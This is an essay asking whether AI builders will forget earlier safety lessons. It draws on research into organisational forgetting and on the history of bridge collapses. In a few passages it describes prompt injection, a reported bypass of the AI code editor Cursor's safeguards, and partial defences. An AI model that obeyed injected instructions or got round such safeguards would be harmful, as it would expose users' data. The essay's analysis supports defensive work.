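# Will AI engineers forget the safety lessons of their predecessors?

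## What it means for a field to forget a safety lesson

Engineers have learned much of what they know about safety from failures. A bridge falls or an airliner crashes, investigators work out why, and the profession changes its designs, codes and teaching to prevent a repeat. Sometimes that knowledge does not reach later engineers who never saw the accident, and they repeat a failure that an earlier generation had understood.

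The same could happen in artificial intelligence (AI). Many of the people who build with AI are new to the field, and AI systems now do a good share of the building. Some of the lessons at risk come from AI's short history, and others come from ordinary software, because an AI product is still software and can fail in the same ways.

### A dispute about memory

In *Forgetting the past* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger 0x4d44 compared the people who build AI tool connectors with the designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which collapsed in a 40 mph wind in 1940. Wind had already brought down several earlier suspension bridges. A connector is a small program that links an AI model to other software. A language model on its own only produces text, but with connectors it can query a database, change files or send messages. The connectors in the essay follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP),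 an open standard that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released in November 2024. Outsiders think MCP spread much faster than Anthropic expected, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world* (2025), which reports that Anthropic's rival OpenAI adopted it and Microsoft built it into Windows.

0x4d44 argues that many of the weaknesses in these connectors are basic errors that programmers have understood for decades, and that the people making them have failed to learn from earlier generations. The blogger calls youth "one likely contributing factor", reasoning that many AI engineers lack the "battle scars" because they were not around when similar shortcuts turned out badly. The blogger also cites a culture that prizes shipping quickly and investors who want to see fast adoption before the next round of funding.

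The essay has no data on anyone's age or experience, but it cites a survey in which 45% of vendors called the security risks "theoretical" or "acceptable" and another 25% did not reply. That result doesn't fit well with youth as the explanation, because a vendor who calls a risk acceptable knows about it and has chosen to accept it. "Theoretical" is harder to interpret, since it might come from someone who has read about the flaw but never seen it do damage, which is close to what the blogger means by missing scars.

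*We've Been Here Before and We Knew It Was Coming*, by the security company Upwind, rejects the idea of a generational gap. One of its headings is "This isn't a memory problem." Upwind holds that the people who decided to deploy AI in 2024 and 2025 knew exactly what they were doing and were responding to incentives. A company that ships early gets the rewards immediately, while the costs of a breach come later and fall partly on customers, shareholders and other firms. Executives also earn no bonuses for preventing breaches. If Upwind is right, remembering past lessons perfectly would change very little. Upwind reads the 1990s the same way, arguing that companies began to take internet security seriously only after worms such as ILOVEYOU and Code Red had made neglect expensive.

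The argument about incentives is good, but there is much less evidence that the people who decided to deploy AI agents knew the risks. Upwind cites security chiefs who laughed in recognition when a speaker at Black Hat, a large security conference, compared AI agents to toddlers in August 2025. But Upwind also describes these chiefs as fighting for a place in decisions about AI deployment. So the people who plainly knew the risks were often not the ones making the decisions, and it is still unclear what the decision-makers knew.

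Speakers at the conference blamed both ignorance and wilful neglect. SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025) quotes Wendy Nather of the password company 1Password on "a whole new crop of people" who were repeating mistakes from years ago. Nils Amiet of Kudelski Security attributed many of the problems to developers who lack security knowledge. In the same talk, his colleague Nathan Hamiel complained that people were wilfully ignoring the risk of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI model will read. All of them could be right about different failures. The cause matters because a course in secure programming helps a developer who does not know about a danger, but it does not stop a manager who knows and ships anyway.

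### The parts of a safety lesson

A safety lesson is a known cause of failure together with a known way to avoid it. Knowing that wind can destroy a light bridge deck is only half a lesson; engineers must also know how to build a deck that withstands wind. A lesson in use has three parts, and a field can lose any of them while keeping the others.

The rule is an instruction to do or avoid something. The rationale is the reason for the rule, including the conditions under which it holds. The skill is the unwritten ability to apply the lesson to cases the rule wasn't written for.

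Engineers can know a safety rule without knowing the rationale for it. In *Legacy security is the real enterprise AI bottleneck*, Suiche recalls that security people spent twenty years teaching engineers not to fetch a script from the internet and run it in the same command. The rationale for this rule is that the user has not read the script, and whoever controls it can use all of the user's permissions to control the computer it runs on. Suppose a developer wants an AI agent to fetch figures from another company's service, and installs a connector that a stranger wrote. A developer who knows only the rule sees nothing wrong, because no script is involved, but one who also knows the rationale can notice that this too means running unread code from outside. Suiche considers it the same pattern, and unnecessary when a plain request for data would do, but grants that some jobs do need a third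 party's code to run inside the agent's own environment. Telling those jobs from the rest takes skill, since no rule identifies them in advance.

A lesson's rules, rationale and skills also disappear in different ways. Rules are easy to write down, so they tend to survive somewhere, if only in a document that newcomers never open. The rationale can be forgotten while everyone still obeys the rule, so the loss may go unnoticed until the rule becomes inconvenient and nobody has a good argument against dropping it. Skill mostly leaves with the people who have it. A reviewer who has read thousands of code changes may slow down at the right line without being able to say why, and when that reviewer retires, there will be no record of what was lost.

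Engineers can drop a safety rule without forgetting the lesson behind it. They are right to drop it if the danger has gone or a better protection has replaced the rule, but they can tell that this has happened only if they still know why the rule was made.

### Four causes of a repeated failure

A failure is a repeat if somebody had already documented its cause. A repeat can happen for any of four reasons, and only two of them are forgetting, but much of the writing on AI security treats every repeat as proof that people forgot.

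| Cause | Invented example | Forgetting? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not known to the builders | A shop owner builds a booking site by prompting an AI and leaves the customer list open to anyone, unaware that a database needs access rules. | Yes |
| Lost | A new team deletes an odd-looking check from the payment code; the engineer who added it after a fraud has retired and left no note. | Yes |
| Overridden | A security lead warns in writing that an assistant can read too many files, and the head of product launches it on schedule. | No |
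| Without a remedy | A team uses every known protection against hidden instructions in email, and a newly worded message still gets through. | No |

In the shop owner's case, the field forgot a lesson that the shop owner never knew. Other practitioners had learned it, but it did not reach the shop owner, who needed it. In the payment example, the organisation itself once knew the lesson and failed to retain it.

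Classifying a real case starts with whether a workable way to avoid the failure existed when the builders did their work. If none did, they had no complete safety lesson to forget. If one did, warnings, meeting notes and replies to bug reports can show whether anyone with a say in the decision knew about the danger and went ahead. Without such evidence, an older design, an incident report or a deleted test may show that the organisation once knew better. The remaining possibility is that the builders did not know, which is the hardest of the four to prove because people seldom record what they do not know.

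A case counts as an override only if the people who built and approved the product knew about the danger. If the company's security staff understood it but nobody consulted them, the case doesn't qualify. The laughter at Black Hat is therefore weak evidence of an override.

Published guidance can mislead in the same way. Crosley, in *The Agent Stack Has a 1998 Problem*, discusses a flaw that shipped in Cherry Studio, a program for working with AI models, a year after the connector protocol's security guidance had covered that kind of error. Crosley concludes that "The gap is not knowledge." The dates show that a remedy existed, but not whether the programmers had read it. Crosley then attributes the problem to the distance between a specification's security appendix and the typical connection that someone wrote last week. That description fits a programmer who never opened the appendix at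 least as well as one who read it and did not bother to apply it.

A company's reply to a bug report is better evidence of what it knew. At Black Hat, researchers from the security firm Zenity described how they had bypassed the safeguards of Cursor, an AI code editor. SC Media reports that when they told Cursor's maker, it replied that this was a known issue, that connections of this kind were inherently risky, and that the filter settings needed adjusting. The company knew about the weakness, but a customer who had never heard of the settings might not, so the same weakness can be an override by the seller and an unknown danger to the user.

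Prompt injection is the difficult case for the remedy test. It happens because language models have trouble distinguishing the instructions they should follow from the material they should only read, a cause that is well understood. At the same conference, Rebecca Lynch and Rich Harang of the chip company Nvidia presented ways to reduce the risk, but none that fully removes it. Harang advised assuming that an attack on the model will succeed and designing the rest of the system to limit the damage, for instance by restricting what the model can reach. Since this partial remedy exists, builders have missed or ignored an available lesson if an attacker steals data that the assistant had no need to see. But it would be a mistake to call the theft a result of forgetfulness if the assistant needed the data for its job and the attack got past sound protections.

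To judge whether a failure had a remedy, it seems more useful to ask whether there was a known way to get most of the product's benefit without the failure than whether the company could have declined to build it. A company can always decline, so if that always counted as a remedy, no failure would lack one, and readers could not tell a gap in research from a lapse in judgement. Sometimes, though, going ahead is an override, as when a firm knows a danger has no cure and exposes strangers to it when it could easily have waited.

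One cause can also lead to another over time. Suppose a company's managers knowingly make exceptions to a rule, and the exceptions become so common that new staff never see anyone follow it. Five years later, the staff may not know the rule existed. If so, Upwind could be right about the people who deploy AI today and 0x4d44 right about the ones who come after them.

### The new practitioners

Four groups are now taking up work that a smaller, more experienced group used to do, and a safety lesson would have to reach each of the four by a different route.

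New staff at AI companies are the group closest to the models. Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which took the numbers from the company's registration filing. More than four in five employees must therefore have joined in the previous 21 months. The total covers every kind of job, and some of the new engineers will have brought long experience from elsewhere. But almost none of these newcomers can remember first-hand why Anthropic made its early decisions. They have to learn the reasons from colleagues or from whatever was written down.

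A second group is software developers who build products on models that other companies trained, including the makers of many connectors. These developers may know a lot about programming but little about how language models fail. They are hard to count because joining them takes little more than an account with a model provider and a few lines of code.

In vibe coding, people describe the software they want, an AI agent writes it, and they read little or none of the code. They often have no programming background. Lovable, a Swedish company that runs one of the popular vibe coding services, said that 80% of its builders were non-technical, in a report covered in June by Stan's *Lovable* (2026). Its head of growth, Verna, gave a figure of 1.2 million new projects a week in November in *How did Lovable grow so fast?* (2026). Lovable's *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026) counted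 more than 60 million projects between the launch in November 2024 and August 2026, an average of under 700,000 a week. These figures count projects, not people, and many of the projects will be experiments that nobody else ever uses. Still, a shop owner who builds a booking site this way has no senior colleague to ask and has probably never taken a course that covers access rules.

The last group is coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and change software over many steps. In October, EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reported figures published by the code-hosting site GitHub. Agents wrote the first draft of 17% of the site's pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) in March 2026, and of more than 40% in September, or 110 million that month. The figures do not measure the quality of the code.

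Forgetting means something slightly different for a coding agent. An agent does not retire, and developers trained its underlying model on text that repeats the standard security rules many times, so it can usually recite a rule on request. The test is whether its code follows the rule when nobody has asked it to. An agent that can recite a rule but writes code that breaks it has the written part of the lesson without the skill, and the person who gave it the task may lack both.

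## How fast practical knowledge decays

Some of what an organisation knows exists only in its workers' skills. Welders get faster at a particular joint with practice, and paramedics learn to judge an injury at a glance. Economists call the loss of such knowledge organisational forgetting. They have studied it mostly in shipyards and aircraft plants, where company records show how much labour each ship or plane took. Their results apply most directly to the parts of a safety lesson that depend on skill, because a written rule can survive without practice.

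### The learning curve with decay

In 1936 T. P. Wright noticed that each aircraft took less labour as a factory built more of them. His estimates led engineers to a rule of thumb that labour per plane falls by 20% whenever the total number built doubles. This learning curve counts a plane finished ten years ago the same as one finished last month, so it assumes that knowledge is never lost.

Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple dropped that assumption in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), a study of the American yards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships of the Second World War. They let the stock of knowledge shrink a little each month:

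K(t) = λK(t−1) + output(t−1)

K(t) is the stock of knowledge in month t, counted in units of output, and λ is the fraction of last month's stock that survives. If λ is 1, nothing is forgotten and K is the total number of units built so far. Labour per unit falls as K rises, usually in proportion to K^(−a), and learning is steeper when a is larger.

The estimate usually quoted from the shipyard study is that a yard keeps about 75% of its knowledge from one month to the next (λ ≈ 0.75). At that rate, a yard that built nothing for a year would have about 3% of its knowledge left (0.75¹² ≈ 0.03). A yard that keeps building replaces what it loses, and its stock of knowledge levels off at one month's output divided by (1 − λ), or about four months' output. Its costs then stop falling but do not rise, so researchers need a period when production slows or becomes erratic to see forgetting clearly.

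Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* used Lockheed's labour records for the 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners it built between 1970 and 1984, when output swung between 4 and 42 planes a year. Labour fell to 226,000 hours for the 112th plane, about a sixth of what the first had taken, and then climbed again. The ordinary learning curve fits the first 112 planes well but the rest badly. When Benkard allowed for knowledge decay in the model, the unexplained variation shrank by more than 70%.

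Benkard's preferred estimate of λ is 0.96 a month, which leaves 61% of the knowledge after a year without production. With Benkard's estimate of the steepness (a = 0.63), a plane built after such a gap would take about 36% more labour than one built before it. This loss is serious, but far smaller than the shipyard figure implies.

The strike by Lockheed's machinists in the last three months of 1977 does not seem to explain the rise in labour, since labour per plane reached a second peak with a plane finished in March 1980. Part of the rise came from a change in the product. In 1978 Lockheed began building a shorter version of the plane, and Benkard estimated that only about 70% of the experience gained on one version carried over to the other. The first of the shorter planes took roughly 25% more labour than an older type would have. A field that often replaces its products can therefore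 lose usable experience even if all its workers stay.

### The dispute over staff turnover

Early studies could not find an effect of staff turnover on forgetting, although turnover is the obvious explanation. *Turnover-induced Forgetting*, by López and Suñé, recounts that Argote's team controlled for hiring and firing at the shipyards and concluded that neither contributed significantly to changes in productivity. A later study of 36 pizza shops, which Argote and Epple also worked on, could not confirm a link either.

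Benkard suspected turnover at Lockheed, partly because a union contract gave senior workers first claim on vacancies and let them displace junior colleagues during layoffs, but he had no employment records to test the idea. Filling one vacancy could move as many as ten people into unfamiliar jobs, so workers could stay with the company and still leave the tasks they had experience in.

*On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) tracked the experience of individual paramedics, using records of about 613,000 ambulance runs to injured patients in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005. It measured performance on the runs from 2001 onwards by the time from the alert to the patient's arrival at hospital. An ambulance company as a whole kept about 70% of its experience from one quarter to the next, or about 25% after a year.

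The researchers then estimated separate retention rates for paramedics who stayed and those who left. From one quarter to the next, companies retained 77% of the experience of paramedics who stayed, but only 37% of that of paramedics who had left. From these figures, David and Brachet attribute about 62% of the forgetting to turnover and 38% to fading skills.

The ambulance data also suggest why earlier researchers found nothing. Those researchers had only hiring and departure rates, which don't reflect how experienced each worker was. Two companies of the same size that each replace one paramedic have the same turnover rate, even if one loses ten years of experience and the other a month. When David and Brachet added such rates to their own model, its estimates did not change.

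Losing much of one's experience can have little effect on performance, though. On the estimates for individuals, a paramedic who attended no injuries for a year would keep only about a quarter of their effective experience, but would take just two minutes longer on an average ambulance run of 36 minutes, because experience has only a small effect on speed. Forgetting the one fact that prevents a disaster could do far more harm, and λ does not measure how much harm a loss does.

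Hiring can also reduce average experience, even when nobody leaves. López and Suñé recorded about a year of shifts at a plant where workers cut salted cod with a mechanical saw. About three permanent employees ran the line in quiet months. Before busy seasons, the company added temporary workers and people from elsewhere in the plant, bringing each shift to six to ten workers. Productivity fell even as the line's cumulative output grew, whereas the ordinary learning curve predicts that productivity rises with cumulative output. The beginners had good reason to work slowly because they were close to a fast blade. If six beginners join three workers who have each done 100 shifts, average experience drops from 100 shifts to about 33. The same dilution can happen at an AI company that hires quickly, even if it keeps all its veterans.

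Other economists doubt that the losses are as large as these studies suggest. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, rebuilt the shipyard data from primary records in the US National Archives and allowed for changes in the mix of ships. The resulting rates of forgetting were much lower than earlier estimates and "may well be zero."

Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, make a similar case about aircraft, arguing that large estimates of forgetting can come from models that omit other causes of rising costs. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed the costs of the MD-80 airliner as economists at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s. According to Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, the three compared production costs before and after strikes at McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed. A strike is a useful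 test because the usual workers stop practising while managers and supervisors fill in for them. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal. A model that included strikes, parts shortages and aircraft grounded for maintenance also tracked the MD-80's costs closely, including a period when they rose as output grew.

The strike evidence is stronger against the shipyard estimate than against Benkard's. After three idle months, the shipyard λ of 0.75 would leave 42% of the knowledge, an effect that would be hard to miss. Benkard's λ of 0.96 would leave 88% and raise labour per plane by about 8%, which could be described as a slight increase. Strikers also return to the jobs they know, so a strike cannot show what happens when people leave for good. For the L-1011, Kleiner and his co-authors had no records of parts shortages and used a substitute measure.

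The 3% figure is not safe to rely on after Thompson's re-estimate. The ambulance result seems much firmer, because David and Brachet could tell who had left and how much experience each person took with them. Dispatchers also sent the nearest available crew, so experienced paramedics could not pick the easy cases. But the result comes from one service in one state, and a paramedic's work depends more than most on individual skill.

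How an organisation stores its knowledge also affects how much it loses. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* (2015) examined 2,732 quality improvement projects at 295 suppliers to a car manufacturer. It found that each year the suppliers lost more than 16% of the quality gains from ordinary experience and 13% of the gains from deliberate projects. They lost less of the knowledge built into technology than of the knowledge held by staff or in routines. This suggests that engineers who want a lesson to last should build it into the equipment where possible.

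### Lessons from rare failures

Shipbuilders and paramedics practise constantly, while a safety lesson may go unused for decades. *Conceptualizing organizational forgetting in a crisis context* (Broekema, 2025) argues that organisations take in lessons when a crisis is fresh, such as just after an inquiry reports, and lose them in the long gaps between crises, partly because staff gradually stop understanding where a lesson came from and what it means. The paper offers a theory of this process but no rate for it. Still, its argument gives a good reason not to apply a factory's λ to safety knowledge. A factory manager can see costs rising within months, but a team that has forgotten how to prevent a rare accident may notice nothing until the accident happens.

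Productivity is a poor guide to safety. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997) examines Calship, one of the largest Liberty shipyards, which had become famous for its gains in output per worker. Those gains, which look like steady progress on a learning curve, coincided with heavier investment in equipment and a higher chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to threaten the crew.

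*Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) studied organisations that launch rockets into orbit. It found that they learned more from failures than from successes, and that knowledge from failures decayed more slowly. If this holds elsewhere, the lessons of a disaster should outlast ordinary know-how.

That literature has a statistical problem, however. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* simulated organisations that learned nothing, and the standard method still reported strong learning. A small example shows the likely cause. Suppose a company has two failures in ten launches by chance, both early. Its later record is perfect, and an analyst who compares those later launches with the company's own average may conclude that the failures taught it something. Using improved methods, the same paper found no direct evidence of learning from failure in liver transplantation. The launch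 result may still be right, but it is weak evidence that AI companies will remember their worst failures.

Drug companies appear to learn after a serious error and then forget. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild and colleagues, 2015) describes this pattern. The study examined 146 pharmaceutical firms between 1997 and 2004, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don’t some organizations learn?* After a serious drug error, a firm ran more extensive clinical trials and published more articles about the results. Over time the press and public lost interest, the lack of new errors made managers feel secure, and firms again prioritized new products and cost cuts.

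Haunschild's team calls the later phase forgetting, but some of it may be a change of priorities by people who still remember the lesson. A manager who shrinks a trial to save money may know exactly why the company enlarged it. The University of Texas at Austin's *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* also lists staff turnover, reorganisation and new executives. These causes are closer to forgetting, since a new executive may not know why the trial was enlarged. Researchers can't tell from a count of trials whether a company forgot the lesson or overrode it.

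The longest record concerns floods. In *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?* (2019), Fanta and colleagues examined 1,293 settlements founded in central Europe over nine centuries, a period with seven extreme floods. For about a generation after each flood, people founded new settlements in safer places, but the next generation built closer to the river again. Fanta's team concluded that the memory of a flood depends on living witnesses and fades within two generations. Some later settlers may have known the risk and wanted the better land or the water, so building near the river doesn't always show that people had forgotten. Still, the timing is what we would expect if witnesses' stories persuaded people and older records did not.

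### The arithmetic of cohorts

If a lesson relies on witnesses, how long it lasts depends on how quickly newcomers replace or outnumber them. A simple model shows how quickly that can happen, and why the way newcomers learn matters even more.

The share of people in a field who witnessed an event falls as e^(−bt), where t is the number of years since the event and b is the entry rate, meaning the number of newcomers per year as a share of everyone in the field. This assumes that witnesses are no more likely to leave than anyone else. In a field of constant size, newcomers replace witnesses at the rate b. In a growing field that nobody leaves, all the witnesses remain, but their share shrinks at the same rate because the total grows.

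Newcomers can also learn a lesson without having been there when others first learned it. If k is the share of the field who know the lesson and x is the share of newcomers who learn it, newcomers move k towards x at a yearly rate of b(x − k).

Suppose a fixed institution, such as a compulsory course, teaches the lesson to a share p of every cohort. Then x is always p, and k settles at p whatever the rate of turnover, though it settles sooner when turnover is faster.

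Without such an institution, newcomers have to learn from colleagues. Suppose each newcomer has one mentor, picked at random, and a mentor who knows the lesson passes it on with probability q. Then x = qk, and the share who know the lesson falls as e^(−b(1−q)t). If q is below 1, this share heads towards zero, because each cohort learns from a field where slightly fewer people know the lesson than before.

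The table compares a slow field, where b is 0.05, with a fast one, where b is 0.35. It assumes that everybody knows the lesson at the start, that the course reaches 60% of newcomers and that mentors succeed 80% of the time. All four values are illustrative.

| Years in the slow field | Years in the fast field | Present at the event | Know the lesson, with a course | Know the lesson, with mentors only |
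| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 4.3 | 22% | 69% | 74% |
| 60 | 8.6 | 5% | 62% | 55% |
| 90 | 12.9 | 1% | 60% | 41% |

The fast field has as much turnover in about 4.3 years as the slow field has in 30, because 0.05 × 30 and 0.35 × 4.3 both come to about 1.5. In the model, good mentors keep the lesson more widely known than a mediocre course would for the first 44 years in the slow field, or 6.3 in the fast one. After that the course does better and the gap keeps widening, so a manager who compared the two methods early on would probably pick the wrong one.

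The slide towards zero depends heavily on the assumption that each newcomer has only one mentor. If every newcomer learns from two randomly chosen colleagues, and each colleague who knows the lesson has an 80% chance of getting it across, the share who know it settles at about 94%. Word of mouth can preserve a lesson if the number of colleagues each newcomer learns from, multiplied by the chance that a colleague who knows the lesson gets it across, is more than one. Rapid hiring makes this harder because it leaves fewer experienced people for each newcomer. The model also leaves out new failures, which would do harm but from which engineers could relearn the lesson.

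The actual entry rate for AI is hard to estimate. Anthropic's growth since the end of 2024 implies a b of roughly 1.0 even if nobody left. At that rate, turnover that takes thirty years in a slow field would take about 18 months. But Anthropic is one exceptionally fast-growing company, and a rate for the whole field would also have to include people who build on other companies' models, many of whom don't work for an AI company. The value of 0.35 should therefore not be read as an estimate for AI.

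Some engineers have seen major bridge failures recur about every thirty years. Converting that interval to 4.3 years is valid only if turnover sets the pace of the cycle. If the pace instead depends on how long designers take to stretch a successful design too far, the rate at which people enter the field isn't enough to predict when the next failure is due.

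## How success hid the reasons for safety margins in bridges

The thirty-year pattern comes from *Structural accidents and their causes* (1977), a paper by the civil engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker. Sibly had written a doctoral thesis on collapses that happen when engineers extend an existing design to a new situation. They examined 143 accidents and picked out a series of famous bridge failures, each exposing a weakness in a type of bridge that engineers had come to trust. The table gives the technical causes as Brady, a forensic engineer, summarised them 35 years later.

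| Year | Bridge | Type | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1847 | Dee, England | Cast-iron girders with wrought-iron ties | The girders bent sideways and twisted |
| 1879 | Tay, Scotland | Truss (a framework of triangles) | The bridge was too weak for a gale |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | Cantilever (arms reaching out from the piers) | Members under compression buckled during construction |
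| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, United States | Suspension | Wind set the deck moving until it broke up |
| 1970 | Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia | Box girder (a hollow beam of welded steel plates) | The plates buckled during construction |

Sibly and Walker argued that the designers had made the bridges as strong as accepted methods required, and that the bridges fell because of "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour."

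Engineers lose sight of the reasons for safety margins gradually. They design the first bridges of a new type cautiously, and the bridges stand. Later designers learn the method of calculation but not the assumptions behind it, so they don't know the range of sizes and weights for which it works. As they build longer and lighter bridges, some effect that was too small to matter in the early ones grows until it determines whether a bridge survives. *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* (2012) notes that warning signs typically appear along the way, but that designers seldom pay them much attention. Success encourages this neglect because a standing bridge gives little indication of how close it is to falling.

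This account covers both limits that engineers had forgotten and limits that nobody had yet found. Only the forgotten ones are evidence that a field loses its safety lessons.

### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

In a suspension bridge, the roadway hangs from cables slung over towers. Wind wrecked many of the early ones. When railways needed to cross wide rivers in the mid-nineteenth century, British engineers responded to these failures by inventing other types of bridge, often at enormous expense, according to NASA (2013). John Roebling, who later designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied the failures instead. *Errors Bridge Centuries* (Levitsky and Petroski, 2009) recounts that he concluded a deck needs weight, stiffness, and diagonal cables, called stays, to steady it. Roebling built several successful bridges on these principles and published his findings, so the profession had both the complete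 safety lesson and the reasons for it in writing.

Engineers commonly stiffened a suspension bridge's deck with a deep steel truss along each side. *Theory and History of Suspension Bridge Design from 1823 to 1940* (1993) identifies wind as a main reason they adopted these trusses. But by the 1930s leading designers thought that heavy traffic and poor workmanship had caused the early collapses, and that the trusses had almost nothing to do with wind, according to the Washington State transportation department's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*. A designer who believes that a truss is there for traffic can calculate what traffic requires, find that the truss is deeper than that, and make it shallower.

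A new method of calculation, the deflection theory, encouraged designers to use less stiffening. The Austrian engineer Josef Melan had shown that the cables and deck carry loads together, so a long, heavy bridge needs less of it. According to Griggs (2022), in *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*, the Williamsburg Bridge of 1903 was the last major bridge to rely on the older method, and its trusses were 40 feet deep. Leon Moisseiff, who translated Melan's work, applied the theory to the Manhattan Bridge of 1909, which had 25-foot trusses. Designers also left out Roebling's stays, which they considered redundant.

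In 1931 Othmar Ammann's George Washington Bridge opened in New York with almost no stiffening. Its deck's depth was only 1/350 of the span, compared with the usual 1/60 for shorter bridges. STRUCTURE magazine's *Othmar Ammann’s George Washington Bridge, NYC* explains that this worked because the bridge was so long and heavy.

Clark Eldridge, an engineer for Washington State, first designed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge with 25-foot trusses, at an estimated cost of $11 million. Federal officials thought this was too expensive, and the state hired Moisseiff, who replaced the trusses with solid steel girders 8 feet deep. The government approved $6.4 million. Moisseiff's deck was as shallow for its span as Ammann's, but it weighed less than a fifth as much per foot. Most of the figures below come from Invention & Technology's *A Bridge That Didn’t Collapse*.

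| Bridge | Main span | Span divided by deck depth | Weight per foot | Effect of wind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| George Washington, 1931 | 3,500 ft | 350 | 31,590 lb | No trouble |
| Deer Isle, Maine, 1939 | 1,080 ft | 166 | 2,400 lb | Severe storm damage in 1942 |
| Tacoma Narrows, 1940 | 2,800 ft | 350 | 5,700 lb | Collapsed after four months |
| Tacoma Narrows replacement, 1950 | 2,800 ft | 85 | Nearly 8,700 lb | No trouble |

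Moisseiff's bridge was also narrow, with a span 72 times its width. Three engineers who reviewed the design in August 1938 acknowledged that this was unprecedented but saw no cause for concern. They had not had time to check the stresses and expressed "full confidence in Mr. Moisseiff". They also cited the George Washington Bridge as a striking demonstration that a bridge could do without a stiffening truss.

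The reviewers reasoned that a bridge needs less stiffening if it weighs much more than its traffic. At Tacoma, the bridge's own weight accounted for about six-sevenths of the stress in the cables. Comparing the two weights is a sensible way to judge how a bridge will handle traffic, but it is of little use for predicting how it will behave in wind. A narrow bridge can pass the test easily because it carries few cars, even if it is far too light to stay still in a gale.

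Several similar bridges were already moving in the wind. David Steinman, a New York bridge engineer, had added stays and cable ties to his Thousand Islands Bridge before it opened in 1938, and he used the same remedy at Deer Isle. The Bronx-Whitestone Bridge in New York, which Moisseiff and Ammann worked on, began to oscillate too. Engineers thought the motion affected only comfort. In January 1939 Steinman's partner, Holton Robinson, wrote that it could upset timid passengers but did not indicate "any lack of strength or safety". Billington and Deodatis's *Performance of the Menai Straits Bridge Before and After Reconstruction* describes a more serious warning from Wales, where a gale damaged the old Menai suspension bridge in 1936.

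The engineers at Tacoma expected some motion but thought such a long bridge would be heavy enough to damp most of it. The deck heaved during construction, so in May 1940, two months before the bridge opened, they fitted hydraulic buffers. They also added cable ties and commissioned wind-tunnel tests, but the motion continued. They turned down an offer of help from Steinman, although it is unclear whether his stays would have saved the bridge. Until then the deck had only risen and fallen, but on 7 November, in a wind of 42 miles per hour, it began to twist, tilting up to 45 degrees each way until it broke apart.

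Engineers disagreed about whether the profession had forgotten the danger. J. K. Finch, a professor at Columbia University, reviewed a century of wind failures four months later and concluded that the old difficulties "had simply been forgotten". The three members of the official inquiry wrote instead, in a passage reprinted in a second article by Griggs (2022), that nobody had realised that the forces that had destroyed much lighter and shorter bridges would affect one of this size. On that account, engineers remembered the collapses but thought them irrelevant. Ammann was a member of the inquiry, and his own Bronx-Whitestone Bridge had the same trouble, so he had some reason to prefer the explanation that was kinder to engineers.

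Both accounts can be right, because engineers can remember a collapse without remembering what caused it. The old collapses were well documented, but a designer who blamed them on bad workmanship could still repeat the mistake. Someone who understood Roebling's reasoning would have asked whether the new bridge was heavy and stiff enough, and would not have been reassured by its great length.

The pressure to save money mattered, but there is little evidence that anyone knowingly overrode the lesson. Eldridge objected to the cheaper design, yet he told a newspaper after the opening that the bouncing was not dangerous. David Glenn, a federal field engineer, refused to accept the bridge because of what he called faults in the design, and officials overruled him. That would count as knowingly overriding the lesson if those faults concerned wind.

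A remedy was available. According to WSDOT, engineers who have studied Eldridge's original design believe a bridge built to it would still be standing. Tacoma therefore looks like a case of engineers forgetting a lesson, specifically the reason for earlier safety margins. The timing also fits, since the last major suspension bridge to fall had been the Niagara-Clifton Bridge in 1889, 51 years earlier. In the cohort model's slow field, only about 8% of engineers working in 1940 would have been in the profession when it fell.

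### The other failures in the sequence

The Dee Bridge failed in a way its designers did not understand. They thought its wrought-iron ties gave it a reserve of strength, but the ties added to the forces compressing and bending the girders. In American Scientist (2004), Henry Petroski, an engineer and historian at Duke University, writes that a government inspector passed the bridge in 1846 despite opposing this kind of girder. The inspector virtually admitted that he had given way because so many apparently successful bridges already used it. The railways had not yet had a serious collapse to show that his doubt was justified.

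The Quebec Bridge collapsed mainly because its design went beyond what anyone had tested. Engineers applied rules that had worked for ordinary columns to enormous steel ones, and a critic quoted in Invention & Technology's *How Engineers Lose Touch* complained that they had no experiments to confirm that the rules still held. The project's managers also lacked the skill to notice trouble. Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer, never visited the construction site. Peter Szlapka, the principal design engineer, did visit, but had no field experience to help him interpret the warning signs. Of the 86 workers on the bridge when it fell, 11 survived.

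The box girder failures of 1970 had mixed causes. Small irregularities in the plates and stresses left by welding made the girders buckle in ways that designers had not expected. But Lee, Mohan and colleagues (2013), in *A Study of U.S. Bridge Failures (1980-2012)*, also blame the West Gate collapse, which killed 35 people, on bad decisions by the contractor. Workers assembled the girder in two halves, an uncommon method, and engineers had miscalculated how much load it could carry.

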